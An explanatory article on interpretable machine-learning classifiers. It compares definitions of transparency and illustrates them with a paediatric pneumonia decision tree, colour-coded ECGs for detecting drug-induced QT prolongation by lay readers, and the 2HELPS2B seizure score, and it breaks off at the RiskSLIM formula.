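# Intrinsically transparent classifiers and the people who are meant to understand them

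## What a transparent classifier is, and who is meant to understand it

A classifier is a rule or trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes, often with a probability. Examples include spam filters and tools that sort patients into high and low risk. Some classifiers are short enough to fit on an index card. Others combine their inputs through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can usefully trace how they reached a particular answer. Researchers call a classifier intrinsically transparent (many write "interpretable" or "ante-hoc interpretable") when its structure lets a person follow how it decides. This definition is hard to apply mainly because people differ a good deal in what they can follow.

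### A tree with two questions

A decision tree, the usual first example, is a series of questions about the input, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The points where the path divides are called splits, and the verdicts are called leaves. *Infection with and Carriage of Mycoplasma pneumoniae in Children* (Meyer Sauteur, Unger and colleagues, 2016) describes a tree with two splits, meant for doctors treating children who caught pneumonia outside hospital. The doctor wants to know whether the cause is likely to be *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the usual first antibiotics do not kill.

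The doctor first asks whether the child has had a fever for more than two days. If not, the child is outside the high-risk group and the doctor can stop there. If so, the doctor asks whether the child is older than three. Only a child for whom both answers are yes belongs to the high-risk group. Except in very severe disease, Meyer Sauteur and colleagues would reserve macrolides, a class of antibiotic that does work on this bacterium, for that group.

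A six-year-old girl has had a fever for four days. That is more than two days, so she passes the first split. She is also older than three, so she passes the second and is in the high-risk group. Her two-year-old brother has had a fever for five days, so he passes the first split, but he is too young to pass the second. Nothing else about either child affects the decision, including the cough and the chest X-ray. If the girl's fever had begun yesterday, she would not have passed the first split. A reader can follow both decisions completely and say what would have changed them.

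The tree comes from data on 253 children in Zurich, 32 of whom had the infection. A reader can follow the tree without knowing this, but the information matters a great deal for judging whether to rely on the answer.

### Transparent from the start, or explained afterwards

The alternative to a model that people can read is a post hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method produces after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, attacks the form in which a second, simpler model imitates the first and people read the second. Reverse-engineering a trained neural network is also post hoc. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, puts attempts to visualise what a network has learned in the same category.

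Rudin's objection is partly logical. If the second model matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first, so it must differ somewhere, and the reader does not know where. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. Worse, it can agree on the answers and still misdescribe how the original reached them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. But both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that names race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the original explicitly used race. Such an explanation is called unfaithful because it does not match what the original computes.

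In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) use "transparent" to mean that the user can readily understand the account of a decision and that this account is identical to the model's own logic. This definition excludes a readable account that only imitates the model's logic, as well as a printout of a million weights, which is faithful but too hard to understand.

The line between the two camps is less sharp than this suggests, because an explanation produced after training can still be true. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a program can take a large trained decision tree, find two neighbouring leaves with different verdicts, and report the one fact that separates them. For the six-year-old, it would report that she would have been outside the group if she were three or younger.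 Rudin's dilemma applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, whereas a statement about one case can be exactly right because it leaves the rest out. For Sokol and Vogt, truthfulness depends on where the information comes from. Information taken directly from a transparent model, in terms of the same inputs, is truthful even if it is extracted after training, but information from a separate model is not guaranteed to be.

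### Three definitions, and where they part

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning the person can state, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training converges on a single solution.

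A parent or nurse can have the first two levels for the pneumonia tree without the third. The card doesn't show how the cutoffs of two days and three years were chosen, or whether the same procedure would give the same numbers in another city.

Lipton is sceptical of calling whole families of models interpretable, because a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. Whether a tree is simulatable also depends on whether the person must grasp the whole thing or only run it. A tree with ten questions on every path can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, far too many to hold in mind, but classifying any one patient takes only ten questions. Even in a decomposable model, such as a linear model where each input has a weight, a reader who takes a weight at face value may misinterpret it. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, may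 be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Rudin defines the matter from the builder's side. An interpretable model, in this view, is one whose form obeys constraints suited to the domain, and since domains differ there can be no all-purpose definition. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem:

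$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f) \quad \text{subject to InterpretabilityConstraint}(f)$$

Here *f* is a candidate model from a family *F*, each *zᵢ* is one training case with its correct answer, and the loss measures how wrong the model is on that case. The constraint is a requirement the model must meet, such as being a decision tree. The penalty increases with the model's complexity, and *C* sets how heavily it counts.

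As a hypothetical example, suppose the loss is the share of children the tree misclassifies, the penalty is the number of leaves, and *C* is 0.01. Each extra question adds one leaf, so it is worth including only if it cuts the error by more than one percentage point. With 253 children, it must correct at least three misclassifications, which keeps the tree small.

For tables of meaningful facts such as age and fever, the constraints usually include sparsity, meaning few inputs or few rules. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, because a model that used only five pixels would not help anyone understand its predictions. The constraint might instead be that the model compares the image with stored examples. Other constraints require that risk never fall as some input rises, or that the model obey a law of physics. Rudin and colleagues concede that solving the formula does not guarantee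 a model interpretable enough to use in practice. They also distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and they generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data.

*The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2023) defines interpretability by who must understand the model. A model is interpretable if "experts in the field" can easily comprehend its decision process, in reasonable time, from its design and their domain knowledge. It is only explainable if those experts need additional tools and elaborate considerations after the fact.

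All of these definitions seem to give the same answer for the pneumonia tree itself, but they differ when the girl's father uses it. He can answer both questions and reach the result, so the tree is simulatable for him. Under the definition of Lisboa and colleagues, his success doesn't count because he is not an expert in the field. Under Rudin's, the tree qualifies by its form, regardless of who uses it.

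If the tree kept its shape but its inputs were replaced by two laboratory codes, "marker 7 above 0.4" and then "marker 12 above 1.9", the father could still run it. But he could no longer say what either step means, so the tree would no longer be decomposable. A paediatrician who did not know the markers could not explain the steps either, so the tree would also fail for the experts Lisboa and colleagues have in mind. Because the tree would be as sparse as before, a designer who penalised only the number of leaves would notice no difference, while one who also required meaningful inputs would reject it.

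Rudin's definition is the most useful to someone building a classifier, because a computer can optimise for it, but a designer can satisfy every constraint without meeting anyone who has to understand the classifier. Lisboa and colleagues specify who should understand it but leave out the patient, and Lipton's "person" could be anyone. This is why some later definitions specify a particular user.

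### Intuition and the full picture

Understanding also comes in degrees. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interpretability from understandability, which others conflate. By its definitions, a system is interpretable to the extent that its user can intuit what caused a decision and so predict what the system will do next. It is understandable to the extent that the user can ascertain how it works. The paper's example is a monitoring system in intensive care. When an alarm goes off, the clinician has to see at once how it relates to the patient's vital signs, but doesn't immediately need to know how the system produced it. Someone who analyses the records afterwards and finds an unexpected result needs to know how the system derived it.

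Other authors use different words for much the same contrast. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, adopt a distinction between functional and structural understanding, using the example of a light switch. Functional understanding is knowing that the switch turns on the lamp, while structural understanding is knowing that it closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament, which carries over to other circuits. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, keep the terms of Combi and colleagues, and tie the first to the individual case (which facts drove this patient's score?) and the second to the system as a whole. They quote an intensive-care clinician, from earlier interviews, who wanted "to know the equation to know what the weights are". *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*,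 a systematic review, finds no clear consensus on the two main terms.

A person has an intuition about a classifier when they can say which inputs matter and in which direction each one shifts the result. They have the full picture when they know what every input means, can reproduce the output, and can say where the rule fails.

The last of these conditions makes the full set stricter than what Combi and colleagues call understandability. They count a neural network as understandable once its mathematical form is known, since it is only sums of products of weights and inputs. They add that knowing this form helps a reader little. Suppose a network predicts disease from gene activity and relies on housekeeping genes, which every cell needs. A biologist who can see the equation may still be unable to say why those genes should have anything to do with the disease.

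The father can easily see from the pneumonia tree that a longer fever and a higher age both point towards this bacterium, but understanding the tree fully takes medical knowledge that isn't on the card. The classification is worth making because the common first-choice antibiotics work by blocking cell-wall construction, and this bacterium has no cell wall, so they don't work against it. Healthy children often carry the same bacterium. Meyer Sauteur and colleagues report 21% in a Rotterdam study and 56% in one from San Antonio. A doctor who checks the tree's result with a throat swab may therefore mistake a child who only carries the bacterium for one who is ill with it.

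Resistance is another weak point. In a Swiss sample from 2011 to 2013, 2% of strains resisted macrolides, compared with 97% in a Chinese sample from 2012. With resistance that common, the tree could classify a child correctly and the drug would still do nothing. Infections also come in waves every three to seven years, so "high risk" need not mean the same risk every winter. And some infected children will fall outside the high-risk group. A score model that Meyer Sauteur and colleagues report alongside the tree caught 75% of infected children.

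### Knowledge of the subject, of machine learning, or of neither

The paediatrician in this example is a domain expert, trained in the subject that the classifier is about. The father is a lay user, trained in neither that subject nor machine learning. A third reader, the machine-learning expert, knows how people build such models but may know little medicine. Shown the pneumonia tree, this expert would worry that 32 infected children may be too few to set two thresholds, and would ask whether anyone had tried the rule on children from somewhere else. These are good points that the paediatrician might miss, but the machine-learning expert would not know that resistance to macrolides could make a correct answer useless.

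Even a small classifier can require subject knowledge. *The power of simplicity*, an article on simple decision rules, describes a three-question decision tree from a Michigan hospital, where doctors had to decide which patients with chest pain to send to the coronary care unit. The first question is whether the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows changes in the ST segment, a short stretch after the main spike. Although anyone can follow the tree's branches, answering this question requires knowing how to read an ECG.

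The opposite gap appeared at the same hospital. Its doctors had been sending about 90% of these patients to the unit, although only about 25% had a coronary problem that warranted it. One attempted remedy was a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator that ran a logistic regression, a standard formula that weights each input and turns the total into a probability. It allocated patients better than the doctors did, but they disliked it because they did not understand it, and two researchers from the University of Michigan replaced it with the tree. These domain experts knew what every input meant, but that was evidently not enough to make them comfortable with the arithmetic. Their dislike is weak evidence about comprehension, though, since nobody appears to have measured what they could follow.

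People also come to a classifier in different roles. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish the regular user, the expert user and the external entity, such as a regulator, and note that an explanation a developer finds extremely helpful may be useless to a regular user. Combi and colleagues list nurses, technicians, administrators, students, policy makers and patients among the stakeholders in a medical system. But a person's role is a poor guide to what they know, since a regulator may be a layperson in cardiology and a patient may be a statistician.

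### Why a transparent model can still be incomprehensible

Sokol and Vogt draw the consequence: transparency is necessary for comprehension but does not suffice for it. They condense the argument into a formula, adapted from Sokol and Flach:

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}\,(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context})$$

The upright bar reads "given", as in probability theory, but the expression is not meant for calculation. A reader needs all three of its terms, transparency, context and reasoning, to understand a model. Transparency refers to the parts of the model that are open to inspection, which are its questions, weights or rules. Context covers the situation in which people use the model and what the reader already knows; the original version by Sokol and Flach includes only background knowledge here. Reasoning is the work of using the context to turn what is open to inspection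 into an understanding. A person can do that work, or an algorithm can do part of it, as with the program that compares neighbouring leaves.

Their sharpest example is a sparse linear model on unreadable inputs. Many systems first convert a text or an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that another model has learned to produce and that have no individual names. Suppose a classifier uses just two entries from such a list:

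$$\text{log-odds} = 0.4 + 1.8\,z_{17} - 0.9\,z_{203}$$

Many classifiers add up their evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), before turning it into a probability *p*. If *z*₁₇ is 0.5 and *z*₂₀₃ is 1.0, the sum is 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.4, and the probability is 1/(1 + *e*^−0.4), or about 0.60. The model is extremely sparse, and a schoolchild with a calculator can reproduce all its outputs. But no one, including a machine-learning expert, can say what *z*₁₇ is or why more of it should raise the probability. Sokol and Vogt add that reasoning will hardly help, because readers have no relevant background knowledge to reason from.

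A large decision tree fails for a different reason. People can understand its inputs, but it has too many branches for them to reason about. An algorithm can help by extracting the few rules that apply to one patient, so that the reader only has to reason about those. Even a small tree can mislead, for example when people assume its first question is the most important.

The "not sufficient" half of the argument seems secure, since one example like the embedding model is enough to prove it. The "necessary" half depends on what has to be transparent. Sokol and Flach speak of transparent insights into systems that may themselves be black boxes, and on that reading a true statement about an opaque model could still support some understanding. Sokol and Vogt mean that the modelling process itself must be transparent. Their position paper includes no experiment on how much any group of readers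 understands.

Sokol and Flach extend this criticism to simulatability itself, arguing that a person can replicate a process step by step without understanding it, much as a student can memorise the answers to an exam and then fail on a related problem. For example, a person can simulate the embedding model perfectly without understanding what it is doing.

Anyone who calls a classifier transparent should therefore say who will read it and what that reader can then do that they could not do before. "Humans" is too vague an answer, since the father, the paediatrician and the statistician each see something different in the same two splits. The reader might be able to run the model by hand, predict how a changed input would shift the result, spot a mistake, or decide not to rely on the model at all. Rudin and colleagues insist on this last possibility, because an interpretable model lets people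 decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

Bakumenko and colleagues hold that transparent design prepares a system for user studies but cannot replace them. Sokol and Flach propose to test understanding by having readers answer questions about the model, as teachers do with pupils. Asking readers whether they understand is not an adequate substitute, because people commonly believe they understand a mechanism better than they do, and often find this out only when they have to explain it.

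## A heart tracing coloured so that untrained people can read it

A group at the University of Manchester gave untrained people heart tracings (ECGs) to classify with a small classifier. It sorts the tracings by whether the patient is at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm that some common medicines can cause. Like the pneumonia tree, it has only two inputs, but one is a length of time that the reader has to measure on the tracing, which many doctors do badly. The group therefore coloured the tracing so that people could judge the length by eye.

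### One heartbeat on paper

An ECG plots voltage against time. A normal heartbeat appears as a small bump, the P wave, then a sharp spike, the QRS complex, and then a broader hump, the T wave. The spike occurs as an electrical signal spreads through the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and makes them contract. During the T wave, their muscle cells recover. The QT interval, from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave, is the time the ventricles take to fire and recover. Doctors traditionally measure it by counting the small squares on the paper, each of which represents 40 milliseconds (ms).

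A doctoral thesis from the Manchester group, Alahmadi's *Exploiting an understanding of human visual perception to facilitate human-machine electrocardiogram interpretation* (2021), describes how the movement of charged particles causes these waves. Sodium flowing into the muscle cells produces the spike. Potassium flowing out, balanced by calcium flowing in, produces the T wave. Many medicines happen to block hERG, one of the channels through which potassium leaves. The cells then take longer to recover, so the T wave ends later.

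A patient with a prolonged QT interval often feels nothing, but some parts of the ventricle wall recover later than others. A signal can then circle through the muscle and set off torsades de pointes, a fast, disordered rhythm that can cause fainting or sudden death. Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues (2019) report in *Can laypeople identify a drug-induced QT interval prolongation?* that more than 100 commonly prescribed drugs, including antihistamines and antidepressants, lengthen the QT interval. In some patients, one dose can lengthen it dramatically within a day. An occasional hospital check-up may miss that, so the group wanted patients to be able to read their own tracings at home.

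### A threshold that moves with the heart rate

The QT interval shrinks as the heart speeds up, so no single length is dangerous for everyone. The classifier that the group used, the QT nomogram, is a graph with heart rate along one axis and the QT interval along the other. Its makers plotted 129 reported cases of drug-induced torsades together with control cases, and derived a line above which patients are at risk:

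$$\text{at risk} \iff QT \geq T(\text{HR})$$

Here *T*(HR) is the height of the line at the patient's heart rate.

*Pseudo-colouring an ECG enables lay people to detect QT-interval prolongation* (Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues, 2020) lists 40 tracings from a drug trial in healthy volunteers. One volunteer on the heart drug quinidine had a QT interval of 419 ms at 47 beats a minute, and another on the same drug had 410 ms at 94 beats a minute. The second volunteer is at risk and the first is not, but a lay reader who knows only that a long QT interval is bad would worry about the first.

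At 94 beats a minute the line is at about 410 ms, so the faster heart has just reached it. At 47 the line is at about 490 ms, judging by another volunteer whose 487 ms fell on it at 46 beats a minute, so the slower heart has some 70 ms to spare. The difference is easier to see as a share of the time between beats. Firing and recovery take up 64% of the 638 ms between beats at 94 beats a minute, but only 33% of the 1,277 ms at 47.

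"Longer is worse" is a reasonable guess. It holds at any one heart rate, and a fixed cut-off of 445 ms, chosen with hindsight, would sort 36 of these 40 tracings correctly. But the three at-risk tracings it would miss all come from one kind of patient, those whose hearts beat more than 90 times a minute.

Doctors more often correct the QT interval for heart rate with a formula. The best known, Bazett's, divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds:

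$$QT_c = \frac{QT}{\sqrt{RR}}$$

This gives 419/√1.277, or about 371 ms, for the slow heart and 410/√0.638, or about 513 ms, for the fast one, which is above the common danger threshold of 500 ms. The formula and the nomogram agree on this pair. They disagree on the volunteer with 487 ms at 46 beats a minute. The formula gives about 426 ms, which looks normal, but the nomogram puts that volunteer at risk. Alahmadi and colleagues chose the nomogram because earlier evaluations had found it more sensitive and more specific than the usual formulas, which are unreliable at slow and fast heart rates.

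### How the colours get onto the tracing

The program first finds the tallest point of each spike, which is usually easy, and uses these points to separate the heartbeats and calculate the heart rate. It then looks up the threshold for that rate on the nomogram and draws it on the tracing as a dashed vertical line. Finally, it divides the time around the threshold into nine bands of 40 ms, each as wide as one small square on the paper, and fills the area under the curve with a different colour in each band.

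| Colour | Position of the band | At 94 beats a minute | At 47 beats a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 240 ms before the threshold | 170 ms | about 250 ms |
| Blue | 200 ms before | 210 ms | about 290 ms |
| Green | 160 ms before | 250 ms | about 330 ms |
| Lime | 120 ms before | 290 ms | about 370 ms |
| Yellow | 80 ms before | 330 ms | about 410 ms |
| Orange | 40 ms before | 370 ms | about 450 ms |
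| Dark orange | at the threshold | 410 ms | about 490 ms |
| Red | 40 ms after | 450 ms | about 530 ms |
| Dark red | 80 ms after | 490 ms | about 570 ms |

The fast heart's T wave ends in dark orange, and the slow heart's ends in yellow. The reader no longer has to know either heart rate, because the program has already shifted the colour bands to account for it.

The program places the bands by time alone, counting from just before the peak of the spike, without detecting the end of the T wave. Every heartbeat at a given rate gets the same nine bands, but how much of each band shows depends on the area the tracing encloses. A flat stretch encloses almost no area and so has almost no colour, while a T wave that arrives late fills the orange and red bands.

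### What untrained people managed

In the 2019 experiment, Alahmadi and colleagues first tested what people could see without colour. They showed 30 students and staff who knew nothing about ECGs how to count the squares in a QT interval. Participants then compared pairs of tracings from one man who had taken dofetilide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The upper tracing was always his normal one, with a QT interval of 417 ms, and the QT interval in the lower one was either the same or up to 162 ms longer. His heart rate was 60 throughout. On ten-second strips, half the participants could notice a lengthening of 30 ms, and three quarters could notice 88 ms. Researchers regard even a 10 ms rise as a significant side effect of a drug, so these readers would have missed many significant changes.

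They also had a normal tracing at the same heart rate to compare with, which a patient at home might lack. In the 2020 experiment, Alahmadi and colleagues removed this comparison. They trained 43 people for 15 minutes to find the end of the T wave and to treat warm colours inside the QT interval as a sign of lengthening. Each participant then saw the 40 tracings one at a time, called each one normal or abnormal, and rated their confidence. They went through the whole set with and without colour, in varying order. Half of the tracings were at risk according to the nomogram.

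| | Without colour | With colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of at-risk tracings called abnormal) | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Specificity (share of other tracings called normal) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.935 |
| Smallest noticeable lengthening beyond the threshold | 51.2 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Average time to answer | 8.6 s | 7.9 s |

The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random at-risk tracing as more abnormal than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The smallest noticeable lengthening is the point at which three quarters of the answers were "abnormal". With colour, the average reader found 16 or 17 out of 20 at-risk tracings, compared with 12 or 13 without it, and raised about one more false alarm. Colour helped in much the same way when participants read the tracings bent into a circle, but they preferred the ordinary layout.

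The uncoloured tracings also had the dashed threshold line, so readers could already see the limit for that heart rate. The gain therefore comes from the colour, not the nomogram. This is consistent with the eye-tracking results. People seemed to concentrate on the gap between the T wave and the dashed line when there was no colour, and they looked more at the T wave when colour was added.

The colour design probably causes the extra false alarms. The warm colours begin with yellow, 80 ms below the threshold, so a tracing can look warm and still count as normal. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute the loss of specificity to borderline tracings in the orange band. They argue that a warning there may be useful, because another 40 ms would put the patient at risk.

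For someone who has just started a new drug, that seems reasonable. In wider use, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, because far fewer than half of people are at risk. If 20 people in 1,000 were at risk, readers this accurate would flag about 17 of them and 98 of the other 980, so only about one warning in seven would be right.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to patients. The participants were 30 students and 13 university staff, with an average age of 31. Twenty-seven had a background in computer science and eight in biochemistry or biomedical sciences. They read clean recordings of other people's hearts on a large monitor, and no heart rate in either experiment was above 96 beats per minute. An older patient who is reading a noisy recording on a watch and is worried about the result might do worse.

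The experiment measured whether people's verdicts matched the nomogram's. *New at-home heart monitoring technique could reduce hospital visits* (2020), a university press release on Medical Xpress, calls a computer program then being built on the same technique "intuitively understandable" because people find the coloured picture easy to read. Caroline Jay, one of the researchers, made a narrower claim, quoted in The Engineer: it is simple for lay people to understand *when* they might be at risk. The results support Jay's claim. They don't settle the broader one, because participants could run the classifier but the experiment did not ask them to explain it.

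### Handing the colours to a computer

The group's program can also interpret the coloured tracing automatically. According to Alahmadi, it measures how much of the coloured area is warm, finds the points where the curve's bend changes direction, and applies rules written by experts to reach a confidence rating. Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *An explainable algorithm for detecting drug-induced QT-prolongation*, ran it on 5,050 ECGs from the same drug trial and found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99%. Because at-risk tracings were rare, the published figures still imply that about one alarm in six was false. The deep network in *Detecting QT prolongation from a single-lead ECG with deep learning* reached 87% sensitivity and 77% specificity on the trial's dofetilide recordings, though with a different definition of a prolonged QT interval.

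The researchers also had a computer learn a decision tree from the data in place of the experts' rules. The tree overfitted, meaning that it picked up quirks of its training examples, and Alahmadi and colleagues judged that it lacked clinical validity. A focus group favoured the experts' rules, which made medical sense, even though anyone could follow the tree branch by branch. In a University of Manchester summary, a clinician from the focus group praised the program for "bridging the important gap between being fully manual and fully automated" and expected it to help people trust the result. This is one clinician's opinion and doesn't test whether people understand the program.

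More recently, researchers have given the coloured pictures to neural networks. *Human-like visual computing advances explainability and few-shot learning in deep neural networks* (Alahmadi and Hasan, 2025) used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on other pictures. Its accuracy on ten-second strips was 97% with colour and 87% without when it had only one example of each class, and 98% and 94% when it had five.

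Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two networks of the same kind on the drug trial, one with coloured heartbeats and one with uncoloured heartbeats. They tested both on 873 people with epilepsy from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The AUC was 0.90 with colour and 0.72 without. At the standard setting, the colour network found 85 of 125 at-risk heartbeats, against 23 for the other, but it also raised 983 false alarms.

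Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi (2026), in *Vision—language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images*, tested BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with written descriptions. Without further training, its performance was close to guessing. After the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.90 for coloured images and 0.83 for plain ones. Mentioning the colours in the written description made no difference.

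A person can read the coloured picture that goes into the network, but the network's calculation is as opaque as before, and the researchers still needed post hoc methods to guess which parts of the picture mattered. Hutchinson and colleagues compared eight such methods. The explanations at first looked far more faithful for the colour network, but that advantage disappeared on the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly, and for three methods it reversed.

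### Does the colour give the answer away?

Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi themselves raise the main objection to these results. The program derives the colours from the nomogram, and the researchers also use the nomogram to mark the answers. A model that does better with colour is therefore "reading the answer rather than inferring it", and its higher score is little evidence that colour has medical value. The same objection applies to the 43 lay readers, whose answers the researchers marked in the same way. No experiment compared the colours with what later happened to patients' hearts.

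This criticism seems right for the neural-network scores but is less convincing for people, because the coloured bands alone don't show whether a heart is at risk. A healthy heart and an endangered one beating at the same rate get identical bands, and the reader still has to see where the T wave ends, which is difficult. One widely used computer system failed to detect a long QT interval in 52.5% of the patients who had one. If the colours alone had been enough, the lay readers probably would not have missed one at-risk tracing in six.

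Hutchinson and colleagues say that a colour map "adds no information", since a computer can calculate it from the signal. That is true of information about the particular heart, but the colours also add a threshold that other researchers derived from other patients, which nobody could work out from a single tracing. A cardiologist may already know the threshold, but a lay reader almost certainly doesn't.

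The colours may not teach a reader much about the heart. Participants learned where recovery ends on the tracing and that a late ending is a bad sign. They didn't need to learn that the limit comes earlier in a faster heart, because the program adjusts for heart rate. Someone who believed before the experiment that a longer recovery is always worse could get excellent results and still believe it afterwards. Given only the numbers, 419 ms at 47 beats a minute and 410 ms at 94, such a person would probably pick the wrong volunteer.

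These readers had an intuition about the QT interval, but perhaps not about the heart rate. This would be easy to test by asking them about pairs of numbers like these, or by removing both the colours and the dashed line after some practice and seeing whether they had improved. One more sentence in the training might be enough to teach them about the heart rate. A patient who only needs to know when to seek help can manage without this knowledge, much as people use a thermometer without knowing how it works, but cannot tell when the program has miscalculated the heart rate and put the colours in the wrong place.

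### A patient and a doctor with the same tracing

Suppose a woman who has recently started a new medicine sees orange and red under the T wave on her home recording. With only 15 minutes of training, she can tell that her heart is recovering late for its current rate and, if last week's recording was green, that something has changed. She can also point to the part of the tracing that worries her and knows that she should call someone, which may be all she needs that evening.

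A doctor would look at the shape of the T wave as well as where it ends. Drugs that block only the hERG channel can make the T wave flat, lopsided or notched. A very large T wave that merges with the small U wave following it is a known warning sign of torsades. The colouring leaves these shapes visible, but gives the patient no reason to treat a notch differently from a smooth hump in the same colour.

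The doctor would also ask what she is taking. Johannesen, Vicente and colleagues (2016), researchers at the US drug regulator, explain in *Automated Algorithm for J-Tpeak and Tpeak-Tend Assessment of Drug-Induced Proarrhythmia Risk* that a long corrected QT interval is a sensitive but not specific sign of torsades risk. Some drugs that lengthen the interval also block the currents that flow into the heart cells, and these drugs often have no link with torsades. Two patients whose ECGs show the same colours can therefore have very different risks. The trial behind the coloured ECGs included drugs of both kinds, and according to Hutchinson and colleagues, its designers wanted to show that the length of the interval alone predicts risk poorly.

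Measurement error is another problem. When a T wave is flat or runs into the next wave, even experts can disagree about where it ends. A noisy recording can contain false peaks, which would distort the heart rate and shift the colours. *Advanced QT interval analysis in long-term electrocardiography* points out that the QT interval varies over the day and with the amount of drug in the blood, so even a good recording may be made at the wrong moment. A doctor who doubts a result can repeat the recording or order a longer one. The patient could repeat it too, but only if somebody has told her that one green tracing doesn't settle the question.

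The nomogram is reliable only for heart rates between 40 and 100 beats a minute, which is partly why Hutchinson and colleagues excluded rates outside that range. The colours are therefore untested for a patient with a racing heart. Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized, intuitive & visual QT-prolongation monitoring using patient-specific QTc threshold*, add that sex, age, genes and the patient's own interval before treatment all affect which length is dangerous. If a patient's QT interval at 60 beats a minute rises from 380 to 450 ms, it is still below the nomogram's line, but a rise of more than 60 ms is itself a warning sign. They tied the colours to each person's own drug-free interval, and report a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 each for detecting such a rise. This method requires recording the patient's interval before the first dose.

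The colour scale runs from purple and green to orange and red, and Hutchinson and colleagues note that they did not assess how well colour-blind readers could use it. Those readers would still be able to see the dashed line.

Many doctors can explain all of this and still measure the QT interval badly. Alahmadi and colleagues cite research in which QT specialists classified tracings with 96% accuracy, while other clinicians, including some who read ECGs routinely, scored below 25%. In another study, students who had learned a simple way to find the end of the T wave did better than cardiologists. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the Manchester experiments, which used different tasks, but they suggest that a patient with coloured bands might sometimes spot a late T wave that her doctor overlooks on a plain tracing. The group thinks the colours could help clinicians too,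 especially in emergency departments, but its 2019 and 2020 reading experiments included only people who had never learned to read an ECG.

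## A seizure risk score that can be added up by hand

2HELPS2B is a point score for hospital patients at risk of seizures. Five of its six items come from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Unlike the coloured ECG, which made a tracing easier to read, the score simplifies only the arithmetic. Many seizures in very ill people cause no visible movement, so only an EEG reveals them. Continuous monitoring is expensive in staff and equipment, and the score helps doctors decide how long each patient needs it.

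### Six items and a total

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) lists the score's items, whose initials and numbers make up its name.

| Item | What counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency above 2 Hz | A repeating pattern that recurs more than twice a second (one harmless type excepted) | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
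| Lateralised patterns | Discharges or slow waves that repeat on one side of the brain, or discharges that repeat independently on both | 1 |
| Plus features | Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a lateralised pattern | 1 |
| Prior seizure | Past epilepsy, or a recent event that looked like a seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | Short bursts of fast rhythmic activity, under ten seconds long | 2 |

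The user adds the points and looks up the risk. The last two columns show how many patients with each total had a seizure, in the original data and in a later group.

| Total | Predicted risk | Original data | Later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% (over 95% for 6 or 7) | 84% | 93% |

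An invented patient, a 61-year-old man, is drowsy after a bleed on the left side of his brain. Yesterday his right arm twitched rhythmically for a minute, which gives him one point for a suspected seizure. In the first hour of his EEG, sharp discharges repeat once per second over the left side, which adds one point, and fast activity superimposed on them adds another. The discharges are too slow to earn the frequency point, and the reader finds no isolated spikes or brief bursts. His total is 3, which corresponds to a predicted seizure risk of 50%. Struck and colleagues recommend at least 24 hours of monitoring for a total of 2 or more, 12 hours for a total of 1, and nothing beyond the first hour for a total of 0.

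### How a computer chose the points

The points come from RiskSLIM, a method that Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, designed to learn such scores from data. It solves this problem:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \mathcal{L}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i \langle \lambda, x_i \rangle}\right) + C_0 \lVert \lambda \rVert_0$$
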